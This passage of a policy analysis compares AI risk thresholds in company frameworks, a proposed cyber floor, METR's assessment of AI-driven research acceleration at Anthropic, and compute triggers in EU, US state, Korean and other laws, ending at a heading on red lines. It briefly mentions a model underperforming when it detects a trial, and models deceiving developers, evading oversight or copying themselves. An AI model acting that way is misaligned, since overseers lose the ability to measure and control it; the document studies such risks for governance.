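Under the paper's assumptions, public access with safety filters leaves more than 120 times as much added harm as access for vetted customers. The fact that OpenAI and Anthropic both imposed restrictions in April is therefore weak evidence that their precautions were similar. To compare them, an auditor would need to know how many unsuitable customers each company accepted, how often users got around its safeguards, and how well it protected accounts and model weights.

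### Why there is a floor for cyberattacks and none for biological weapons

Anterola and colleagues accept that the harm calculation does not determine where the cyber floor should lie. Under public access, even a model that never completed the test network would add $49.9 billion of harm a year, about fifty times the reference figure. They instead place the lowest level of the floor at the first full completion of the network, because no model had managed this before 2026 and because a cutoff of zero is easier to defend than one of, say, 5 per cent. Once a model's completion rate was distinguishable from zero, its developer would have to strengthen the safeguards. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would both have crossed this floor in April.

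The statistical rule needs more work because one lucky run can still satisfy it. To prevent this, the rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, but it uses a Clopper–Pearson interval, whose lower end is above zero after any success at all. One completion in ten runs gives a lower end of about 0.25 per cent. A model that completes the network 5 per cent of the time would cross the floor in about 40 per cent of ten-run tests and 92 per cent of fifty-run tests. If the lower end had to exceed 1 per cent, a model would need at least two successes in ten runs, but somebody would then have to justify the figure of 1 per cent.

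Anterola and colleagues insist on fixing the number of runs, the software around the model and the budget of 100 million tokens in advance. The budget matters because performance kept improving as models received more tokens, with no sign of levelling off. A model that never completes the network on 100 million tokens might do so on a billion. If companies accepted "non-zero completion" without specifying a budget, they would still have different thresholds despite agreeing on a number.

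The paper sets no floor for biological weapons because no biological test comes close to meeting its three criteria: models have not already mastered the test, outside groups have validated it, and it covers the whole path to causing harm. Models have mastered some of the tests of written knowledge, and the tests of practical work are incomplete or belong to one company. The cyber network does come close to meeting the criteria, although other groups have not yet replicated the results.

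Anthropic's own trials come closest to measuring the real risk. They compare how well people draw up plans with and without a model. Opus 4 multiplied scores by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just short of the factor of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and the results have no confidence intervals, so the rise and the fall may both be due to chance. A model might also detect that it is in a trial and give less help than it could.

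Sophisticated biological attacks are also so rare that experts must judge the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm with almost no history to check their estimates against. Cyberattacks are common enough that records can show when an estimate of their success rate is wrong. Better interviews with experts could make the estimates for biological attacks more consistent, but no data could confirm them.

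Anterola and colleagues describe a possible biological floor. It could apply when a model at least doubled an attacker's estimated chance of success, with the gains concentrated in the practical stages where attackers now fail. But a ratio ignores the starting point, so a rise from one in a million to two in a million would count the same as a rise from 10 to 20 per cent.

The companies' wording was therefore a poor guide to where a common threshold was possible. The three lower biological thresholds closely resemble one another but did not lead to a floor. The authors could propose one for cyberattacks, even though Anthropic had no threshold there, because a usable test existed.

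### A floor for automated research

For AI that automates AI research, Anterola and colleagues look for the least demanding limit that all three companies have already accepted. They do not try to estimate harm, because nothing comparable has happened before. They propose a floor of AI progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months.

OpenAI's Critical threshold is five times the normal pace, sustained for "several months", while Anthropic's is double the normal pace over a year. The paper reconciles the two by counting extra progress. At double pace, a company makes 24 months of progress in 12, a gain of 12 months. At five times the pace, it makes 15 months of progress in three, also a gain of 12. The match depends on reading "several" as three and on using the same normal pace for both companies. Google DeepMind's wording, "substantially accelerating", fits almost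 any figure.

They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one. On Anthropic's version of the index, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145 in November 2025 and Mythos Preview scored 161 134 days later, a rate of about 43.6 points a year. That is about 2.7 times the earlier trend, from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, of about 16.4 points a year, and well below the floor of five times. Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to reach that floor.

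2.7 is above Anthropic's own figure of two, but Anthropic's threshold also requires that automated research be a plausible cause. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, the company called the gains it could identify "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". The proposed floor has no such condition. Its rationale is that faster progress raises other risks whatever the cause. This is reasonable, but the floor and the companies' thresholds therefore measure somewhat different things.

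### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026 the non-profit evaluator METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a much closer look at the pace of research inside one company. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the work took 11 weeks and included interviews with roughly 15 employees.

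Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the main benchmark analysis produced a factor of 1.9, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Lorica notes that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

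METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. In an informal poll, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which shows how far personal productivity can differ from the pace of a whole company.

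Even the highest of these estimates, 2.9, is far below the proposed floor of five. The same estimates don't settle whether Anthropic's own threshold of two has been met, because some are above two and others are below it. Anthropic also compares its pace with its fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much, while METR used March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline. If progress was unusually slow in that period, the acceleration looks larger than it was.

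The floor looks different if it is measured by extra progress, which is how it was derived. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic appeared to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the previous two. That is a gain of 12 months, the same amount used to equate OpenAI's limit with Anthropic's. A floor defined as 12 months of extra progress in a year would have been at or near its trigger in October 2026, while the version defined by pace was not close. Negotiators who accepted the argument that the two companies' limits are equivalent would still have to choose between these versions of the floor.

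Anthropic's statements show how easily a judgment can change when a measurement is close to the threshold. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, it wrote in a private version of the same report that exceeding a factor of two seemed plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators.

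METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that the company's previous report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research, partly because it relied on a small staff survey.

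By November, Anthropic was telling investors in its stock-market listing documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thought it already had. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal view, and did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. So the company and an informed outsider, reading the same policy at almost the same time, disagreed about whether Anthropic had already met the threshold.

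Other readers can't settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. The company's reason is plausible, since evidence about what speeds up AI research could help others speed it up. But if that evidence stays confidential, the public can't fully check a common floor of this kind and would have to trust an auditor with access to the data.

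A floor based only on public data would detect acceleration late. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the estimate rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9 once it included recent internal models. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to date each model from when staff could first use it, but expect to use public release dates where companies don't disclose that date. In those cases, a company could stay below the floor for longer by delaying a release.

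### Margins of safety

In February 2025, before the harmonized floors existed, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published recommendations that conflict with parts of this method. They doubted that risk estimates for rare or novel catastrophes could produce a clear line, and expected a very broad range. The biological case supports them, but the cyber case does so only partly, because a broad range can still give a clear answer when all of it lies on one side of the line. Every estimate for unrestricted public access is above $1 billion, while the result for vetted customers depends on the assumptions.

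Raman and colleagues called for "good, not perfect" thresholds, with margins of safety to allow for uncertainty. The cyber floor largely follows this advice, since it applies at the first sign of a new ability without waiting for a precise estimate of harm. The floor for automated research does the opposite by taking the least demanding of the companies' limits. Anterola and colleagues admit that it is backward-looking, because by the time a jump shows up in a model's score, the company already has that model to help build the next one. They see this as a reason for every company to be willing to accept the floor, while on the Berkeley view it is a reason to set the trigger lower. If five times the normal pace were intolerable and the trigger were set at half that, it would be 2.5 times the normal pace, which is within the range of estimates for Anthropic.

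A lower trigger would be harder to agree on. Downs and colleagues' work on treaties suggests that parties readily accept limits that require little of them, and a floor of five required nothing of Anthropic in October 2026. Starting from the companies' own wording also lets each company influence the result. If OpenAI changed its figure from five to ten, the least demanding limit would become ten, even though the danger had not changed. Raman and colleagues would instead have companies, governments, researchers and civil society deliberate over thresholds together. That would reduce any one company's influence, but it would give up the floor's main attraction, that the companies have arguably already accepted it.

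The two approaches also cover different risks. Anterola and colleagues cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated research, the categories the leading companies track. Raman and colleagues include discrimination, toxic content, manipulation and socioeconomic disruption, and warn that a focus on advanced misuse can draw attention away from current harms. The attempt to agree on numbers therefore largely omits the harms AI guidelines mention most.

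Even the cyber floor has nobody to enforce it. Evaluators could check a model's completion rate now, but only a body with legal powers could force a company to let auditors examine its customer vetting and security, or penalise it for unsupported claims. Anterola and colleagues suggest that such powers might come through the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI or a successor to California's law.

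## The triggers that governments have written into law

Since 2023, several governments have used training computation to decide which developers their laws bind. The European Union set its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, while the US federal government, California, New York and South Korea all chose 10^26. China and the United Kingdom have not set one. The laws also differ in what they count towards the threshold and in what a developer must do after passing it.

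### The figures and what follows from them

| Law or approach | Trigger | Status in December 2026 | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | In force, and enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risk, report serious incidents, secure the model |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations | Revoked in January 2025 | Report to the federal government, including on safety tests |
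| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | In force since 1 January 2026 | Publish facts about the model and report critical incidents; large companies must also publish and follow a safety framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Signed, and due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Much the same as in California, with faster incident reports |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP, set by decree | In force since January 2026 | Assess and reduce risks, and monitor for incidents |
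| China | No compute figure | Rules for particular services in force | File algorithms or undergo a security assessment, depending on the service |
| United Kingdom | No compute figure | No statute | Nothing compulsory; a government institute tests models by agreement |

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, which *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* quotes, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore poses systemic risk, if the cumulative computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, taking into account its size, its test results and how many businesses use it. The threshold therefore determines whether the developer or the Commission has to make the first argument.

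The duties for these models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. It can now evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). By November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Lawmakers amended the Act during 2026, but *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) still listed the 10^25 figure as in force in September.

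President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, required the Commerce Department to define which models developers must report on. Until the department did so, the order covered any model trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, apparently before any known model had passed the 10^26 threshold. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* found none above it at the end of December 2024.

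California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A model trained with fewer is not covered by the definition, however dangerous it may be. Every developer of a frontier model must publish basic facts about it, such as its intended uses, and report critical safety incidents. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. A start-up with $400 million in annual revenue and billions from investors could therefore train the largest model in the world without having to publish a framework.

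New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has the same compute figure and revenue limit as California's law. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's comparison, lists the main differences. Developers must report a critical incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A repeated violation can cost $3 million, compared with $1 million in California. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York.

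South Korea's AI Basic Act leaves the compute threshold to a presidential decree. When the Act took effect in January 2026, the decree set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP and added conditions about how advanced the system is and how seriously it could affect people. A system must meet these conditions as well as pass the threshold to fall under the Korean rule, whereas in California passing 10^26 FLOP is enough for any general-purpose model.

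China regulates AI by type of service. Levy and Perl describe binding rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI, with security assessments for generative services that have "public opinion attributes". Under this approach, a small model that reaches millions of readers could need an assessment, while a far larger one used only in a laboratory might not. In 2024 a group of Chinese scholars drafted a law with extra duties for foundation models that reach "a certain level" of compute, parameters or use, but they did not specify a number.

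The United Kingdom relies on its AI Security Institute, which tests models before release by agreement with their developers (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). This approach has no numerical threshold to go out of date, but it depends on companies continuing to volunteer.

These governments all use compute figures to select models for more attention, and none prohibits a model merely for exceeding one. Somebody still has to judge whether a particular model is too dangerous to release. The laws therefore leave open most of the questions that company frameworks leave open, including how much uplift is too much.

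### What counts towards the number

Two laws with the same computation threshold can cover different models, because developers use computation at several stages and the laws may not count the same ones. After the first large training run, developers usually fine-tune a model on specialised data and improve it by rewarding good answers (reinforcement learning). They may also train a new model to imitate an existing one (distillation). Running the finished model to answer questions (inference) also uses computation. The table applies the EU and California rules to four invented models.

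| Invented model | Above the EU's figure? | Above California's figure? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^25 in a single training run | Yes | No |
| 9.5 × 10^25 in the first run, then 1 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes, because the total is 1.05 × 10^26 |
| 5 × 10^24, trained to imitate a model that used 8 × 10^24 | Only if the older model's computation counts | No |
| 5 × 10^24, but with a very large amount of inference for each answer | No | No |

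SB 53 explicitly counts the computation used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. The EU's word "cumulative" has a similar effect, and an explanatory passage in the Act mentions fine-tuning. Executive Order 14110 used the same figure as California but did not make clear whether fine-tuning counted, so it might not have covered the second model in the table. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, would have covered a new model made by fine-tuning a covered one if the developer used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on the fine-tuning.

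*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* estimates that reusing an existing model can cut the computation needed for a new one by up to a factor of ten, which is as large as the gap between the EU's threshold and California's. The first version of the RAISE Act partly addressed this by covering any model distilled from a frontier model, but lawmakers removed that provision when they amended the Act.

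A bigger omission is that none of the compute figures counts inference. According to the same paper, a developer who uses 100 to 1,000 times the usual amount of inference compute can typically cut training compute by a factor of about 100. Within limits, the last model in the table might then perform like one trained with 5 × 10^26 operations, which would be above every figure in force. Each answer would cost far more, so this approach suits a few difficult tasks better than a service with millions of users, but someone designing a weapon may need only a few such tasks done.

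Regulators also have to trust the figures that developers give them. Ansari's study of hardware found that neither the EU nor the United States had set up an independent technical way to check how much computation a training run used. An outside auditor therefore still needs the developer's cooperation to measure it.

### How many models lie between the two lines

At first, the tenfold difference between the thresholds greatly affected how many models exceeded each one. Kumar and Manning (2025) report in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that in April 2025 about 30 publicly available models were above 10^25 FLOP and two were above 10^26. They also forecast both counts for the end of 2028 by projecting the total supply of computation and dividing it among models of different sizes, based on the pattern from 2017 to 2023.

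| | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count in April 2025 | About 30 | 2 | 15 to 1 |
| Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 165 | 81 | 2 to 1 |
| 90 per cent interval for 2028 | 103 to 306 | 45 to 148 | |

The EU's and California's thresholds become more alike in effect as training runs grow. Kumar and Manning estimate that training runs grow by a factor of four to five each year. At that rate, they grow tenfold in about 18 months, which is roughly how long after reaching the EU's threshold the leading developers reach California's. For those developers, the two governments disagree mostly about timing. Developers who are further behind may have models between the two thresholds for years.

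These counts are only a rough guide to how many models each law covers. The EU does not regulate a model that is available only in China, for example, and some duties may fall on companies that modify someone else's model. Kumar and Manning's data also leave out many less prominent models. The April 2025 count is now 20 months old, a long time at these growth rates.

Erben and colleagues propose raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it regularly, according to Ansari's hardware study. The higher threshold would have removed the presumption from about 28 of the 30 models in April 2025, and would remove it from 84 of 165 under the median forecast for 2028. The main argument for the change is that a fixed threshold covers more models every year, many of them far behind the leading models, and a regulator has limited staff to examine them.

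Better algorithms let developers get more capability from the same amount of computation, so a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2028 should be more capable than one trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2023. A compute threshold should therefore fall over time if it is meant to mark a fixed level of danger, but rise if it is meant to pick out the leading models. The AI Act allows the Commission to amend the figure to account for algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware, which on their own are reasons to lower it.

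Kumar and Manning examined a third option, a threshold that moves with the largest training run so far. If it covered all models within a factor of ten of that run, it would apply to a median of 14 to 16 models a year until 2028, which would be much easier for a regulator to plan for. But a developer could no longer tell from its own plans whether the law would apply, because that would depend on what its competitors had trained. The threshold would also stop covering a model once competitors had trained much larger ones, even if the model was as dangerous as before.

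### The reasons lawmakers gave

In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which applied to models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. In his veto message, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) quotes, he objected that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which is open to the same objection because it kept the compute threshold.

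The consequences of passing the figure had changed much more. SB 1047 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have required them to hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down completely. Fines for a first offence could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computation, or $10 million for a model whose computation cost $100 million. SB 53, which the committee called "very light-touch", has no such prohibition, requires no audit, and caps fines at $1 million per violation.

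Newsom may have had other reasons to change his mind. After the veto he commissioned an expert report, and SB 53 follows some of its recommendations. But the sequence fits Downs and colleagues' account of shallow agreements. California's politicians could agree on 10^26 once crossing that threshold mainly meant that developers had to publish documents.

The legislature said it aimed to follow the most advanced models "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It acknowledged that smaller companies' models might also pose catastrophic risks one day, which might require another law. The expert group had warned against relying on a single measure and pointed to the EU's additional criteria as an alternative. SB 53 was inspired by the EU's Act, according to the committee, but it adopted neither the EU's figure nor those criteria.

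SB 53 makes its figure easier to revisit. By January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions. It must consider thresholds used elsewhere and whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them. An earlier draft let the attorney general change the law's scope directly. The final version leaves any change to the legislature, so California will probably adjust its figure more slowly than the Commission could adjust the EU's.

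### Did shared principles narrow the gap?

The United States, the United Kingdom, South Korea and most EU members adhere to the OECD's AI principles. The United States and South Korea set compute thresholds of 10^26 operations, the EU set 10^25, and the United Kingdom has none. Because all of them adhere, adherence cannot explain why their thresholds differ. Changes within one country are more informative. President Biden set the US threshold in Executive Order 14110 and President Trump revoked it, while the United States adhered to the principles throughout.

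The same governor vetoed one of California's two AI bills and signed the other. The United States had endorsed the OECD's principles before both decisions, so that endorsement does not explain why they differed.

Governments converged on training compute as the quantity to measure. The EU and the United States chose it within a few months of each other in late 2023, and California, New York and South Korea followed. Research on scaling laws supported this choice because it found that models improve predictably as developers use more computation to train them. Developers could also estimate compute before training began. A general commitment to safety does not favor compute over other measures. Shared evidence and convenience therefore explain this convergence better than shared principles do, although the principles may have helped to put AI safety on the agenda.

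The matching figures are also weaker evidence of agreement than they seem. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both repeat the executive order's phrase "integer or floating-point operations". Lawmakers in two states are unlikely to have chosen that wording independently, so the three American figures are better treated as one decision that others copied than as three independent ones. South Korea's figure could be another copy or a separate judgement, and we can't tell which from the number alone.

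### How New York came to share California's definition

The closest match between any two governments is the definition of catastrophic risk in SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act. In both, it is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

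- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Both laws exclude harm from information that was already publicly available in a similar form, and harm from lawful activity by the federal government. The text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) follows California's almost word for word.

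These numbers are more precise than the "severe" and "significant" of company frameworks, but they cover only the size of the harm, and neither law sets how likely it must be. Two companies could both estimate a one in 10,000 chance that their model will help someone kill 60 people, and under the same definition one could call that risk material and the other negligible. The definition also doesn't require a company to withhold a model. It mainly determines which risks the frameworks and reports address, and each large developer still chooses its own capability thresholds.

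New York's legislature passed a different bill in June 2025. It defined critical harm as death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage. It prohibited large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of such harm, and required a yearly independent audit. In November, technology groups were pressing Governor Kathy Hochul to reject the bill, Bloomberg Government reported in *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025).

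Hochul responded in December by crossing out the bill's text and replacing it with something close to SB 53, according to sources who had seen the document (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*, 2025). She signed the original bill on 19 December on the condition that lawmakers would amend it. On 27 March 2026, she signed the amended version, which no longer included the prohibition or the audit.

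City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes several points that legislators won back. They kept the 72-hour deadline for reports and secured a new state office with wider authority than California's. They also changed some of the wording, so a developer in New York must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each risk, while one in California must describe how it "approaches" each risk. The new office can write further rules, so the two laws may diverge even though they began with nearly the same text.

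Copying is therefore beyond doubt, but establishing the role of lobbying takes more evidence. The San Francisco Public Press reported that a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others had more than $100 million and campaigned for three months to weaken the RAISE Act. Andrew Gounardes, the state senator who sponsored the Act, said he had felt "a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists during the negotiations. He also confirmed that the governor's office had insisted on California's approach.

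That testimony comes from someone who lost part of the argument, and it does not show who first suggested California's text. Hochul could also have wanted to spare companies two sets of rules. *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025), from the industry group Tech:NYC, praised the alignment for "reducing patchwork policy". Since other industry groups had asked her to reject the bill, California's wording was probably their second choice. The most likely explanation is that lobbying created pressure to weaken the bill and SB 53 provided ready-made text for doing so.

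Lobbying had already shaped the text that New York copied. The California committee lists amendments made "to address opposition concerns", which dropped independent audits, raised the revenue limit from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Companies disagreed about the bill. Anthropic supported SB 53 after spending $200,000 on lobbying to influence it, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

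The casualty threshold became stricter in both California and New York, even as the duties attached to it became weaker. An earlier analysis of SB 53 by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the threshold as more than 100 deaths, and the final bill lowered it to 50. New York's threshold also fell from 100 to 50 when the state adopted California's definition. A lower threshold adds little to a company's burden if its main effect is to widen the range of risks that the company must write about.

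Reporting duties can change even when a law's numerical threshold stays the same. The original RAISE Act required a report whenever someone stole a model's weights. The amended Act, like California's law, requires one only if the theft caused death or injury. The San Francisco Public Press concluded that companies now have to report only after harm has occurred, which is true of three of the four kinds of critical incident in the law. The fourth kind requires a report even if nobody has been hurt. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

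Voluntary commitments influenced both laws. The two legislatures noted that safety frameworks were already an industry practice among major developers, and they made the practice a duty because not all developers were reporting consistently. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as an attempt to convert voluntary commitments into public accountability. This is some of the best evidence that voluntary agreements can lead to binding rules. But the states only required companies to have thresholds and let each company choose its own.

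Congress could override both laws. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the White House's 2026 National Policy Framework for AI calls for federal legislation to override state AI laws, including those that regulate "AI development". Cooley notes that companies must follow the state laws until Congress or the courts act. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to align its recommendations with any federal definition, as far as this is consistent with the law's purpose. Federal legislation could give the states a single threshold whether or not their lawmakers agreed with it, or remove their thresholds without replacing them.

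### One company with two definitions of severe harm

Laws have already changed what companies say they will assess. On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code sets out one way for developers to comply with the AI Act. OpenAI kept its older Preparedness Framework alongside the new document, so readers can compare the two to see which of its choices the law affected.

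| | Preparedness Framework (2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Dropped as a tracked category | Included as "harmful manipulation" |
| Severe harm | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident |
| Legal compute figures | Not used | Used to decide which models the framework covers |

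The older framework's threshold for harm is 40 times higher than the new one for casualties and 200 times higher for damage, if "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion. OpenAI acknowledges that the documents may define catastrophic risk differently, and says the Preparedness Framework reflects its own evolving practice, which sometimes goes beyond the law. Its shorthand for the new threshold mentions only deaths, while SB 53 also counts serious injuries. OpenAI says elsewhere in the document that it covers catastrophic risks as the law defines them, so the omission may make no practical difference.

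OpenAI's inclusion of manipulation shows the influence of European rules in particular. California's definition of catastrophic risk does not mention manipulation, but the EU's code lists it with cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, the same four categories OpenAI adopted. OpenAI had dropped persuasion only a year earlier, so a new legal requirement explains the category's return better than a principle the company had endorsed all along.

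OpenAI accepted manipulation as a category but did not set a threshold for withholding a manipulative model. Its new framework describes three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and expects monitoring a model after release to work better than testing it beforehand.

OpenAI's existing thresholds hardly changed. The second and third tiers for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons closely follow the High and Critical levels of the Preparedness Framework, including the comparison with tools available in 2021. The two laws led OpenAI to cover one more kind of risk and to use a much lower figure for harm. They did not require it to lower the capability level at which it acts, and judging by these tiers, it did not.

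Compute figures also affect which models OpenAI's framework covers. The framework applies to models covered by either California's law, which uses a figure of 10^26, or the EU's, which uses 10^25. For models that OpenAI offers in both places, the framework therefore starts to apply at the lower European figure. A company that sells worldwide can end up following the stricter trigger everywhere, even if the two governments never agree on a number. But this happens only with companies that want to sell in Europe, and only for duties that are easier to carry out once for all markets.

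## Red lines and thresholds that states have been asked to share

Governments could also negotiate a single trigger without waiting for global companies to adopt the strictest one on their own. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies promised to set limits for themselves, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union said they would try to negotiate one.

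### What ministers promised in Seoul

The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) begins with familiar principles, such as transparency, accountability and human oversight. It goes further than most declarations by setting out a plan to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would be severe without appropriate mitigations. The ministers hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France, about nine months later.

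The ministers described two dangerous abilities: the ability to "meaningfully assist" non-state actors in developing, making, obtaining or using chemical or biological weapons, and the ability or tendency to evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. "Meaningfully" is as vague here as it is in the companies' frameworks. The ministers did not name an action that a government would take if a model had either ability. They also left out cyberattacks, the one kind of misuse for which Anterola and colleagues later found a test good enough to support a common minimum.

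The ministers listed criteria that governments might use to assess risk, including a model's capabilities, safeguards, likely uses and misuses, and reach. They did not list training compute, although the EU and the United States had already chosen it for their own rules and South Korea chose it later. These choices are largely compatible with the list, which was open-ended, because a government can use compute to select models and other criteria to judge them. But governments converged on compute without having jointly identified it as a criterion.

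The statement also refers to "robustness against malicious adversarial attacks". The EU endorsed this wording even though its own AI Act covers deliberate attacks under cybersecurity rather than robustness. A government can evidently accept two meanings of the same principle when the difference has no practical consequences.

The signatories included the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Saudi Arabia and Kenya. China attended the ministerial meeting but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

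### Paris, New Delhi and the United Nations

The Paris summit of February 2025 ended with a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that contained no thresholds. About 60 countries signed it, including China and India, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security.

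The United States and the United Kingdom had accepted the more specific promise in Seoul and rejected the more general text in Paris, while China did the reverse. The politics of the moment explains these choices better than the idea that countries drop out as texts become more specific. Both the United States and the United Kingdom had changed government between the two summits, and the new American administration was openly hostile to regulation that might slow its companies.

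The next summit took place in New Delhi in February 2026. At a side event, the organisers of AI Safety Connect, a series of meetings for officials, companies and academics, warned that safety measures were falling further behind the pace of deployment, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). Neither summit seems to have produced the thresholds that ministers had planned in Seoul.

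The ozone negotiators took thirty months to get from the vague Vienna Convention to the numerical limits in the Montreal Protocol. In November 2026, thirty months after the Seoul summit, governments still had no shared numerical threshold for AI. The Seoul ministers had set themselves a deadline, as the ozone negotiators had, but they had not chosen a quantity to measure, and each summit had a new host with its own agenda.

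The United Nations has mostly worked on institutions. In September 2025 the Security Council and the General Assembly met to discuss AI's risks and possible curbs on its use (Klare, 2025, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said at the time that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI.

The General Assembly had also created an independent scientific panel, co-chaired, according to a United Nations transcript, by the journalist Maria Ressa and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* reports that in June 2026 the panel warned of catastrophic harm from AI, whether people misuse it or it acts by itself. Governments would still have to decide how much of that risk to accept.

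Some UN proposals show how much preparatory work remains. In another United Nations transcript, Costa Rica asks countries to develop shared terminology, comparable risk classifications and compatible incident reports before a dialogue in 2027. Without these, two governments could both promise to restrict "high-risk" models but restrict different ones. The Stack reported that the leaders of a UN conference on AI wanted independent assessment like that for medicines and aircraft. That would help settle who does the testing, but assessors would also need a standard to test against.

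### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

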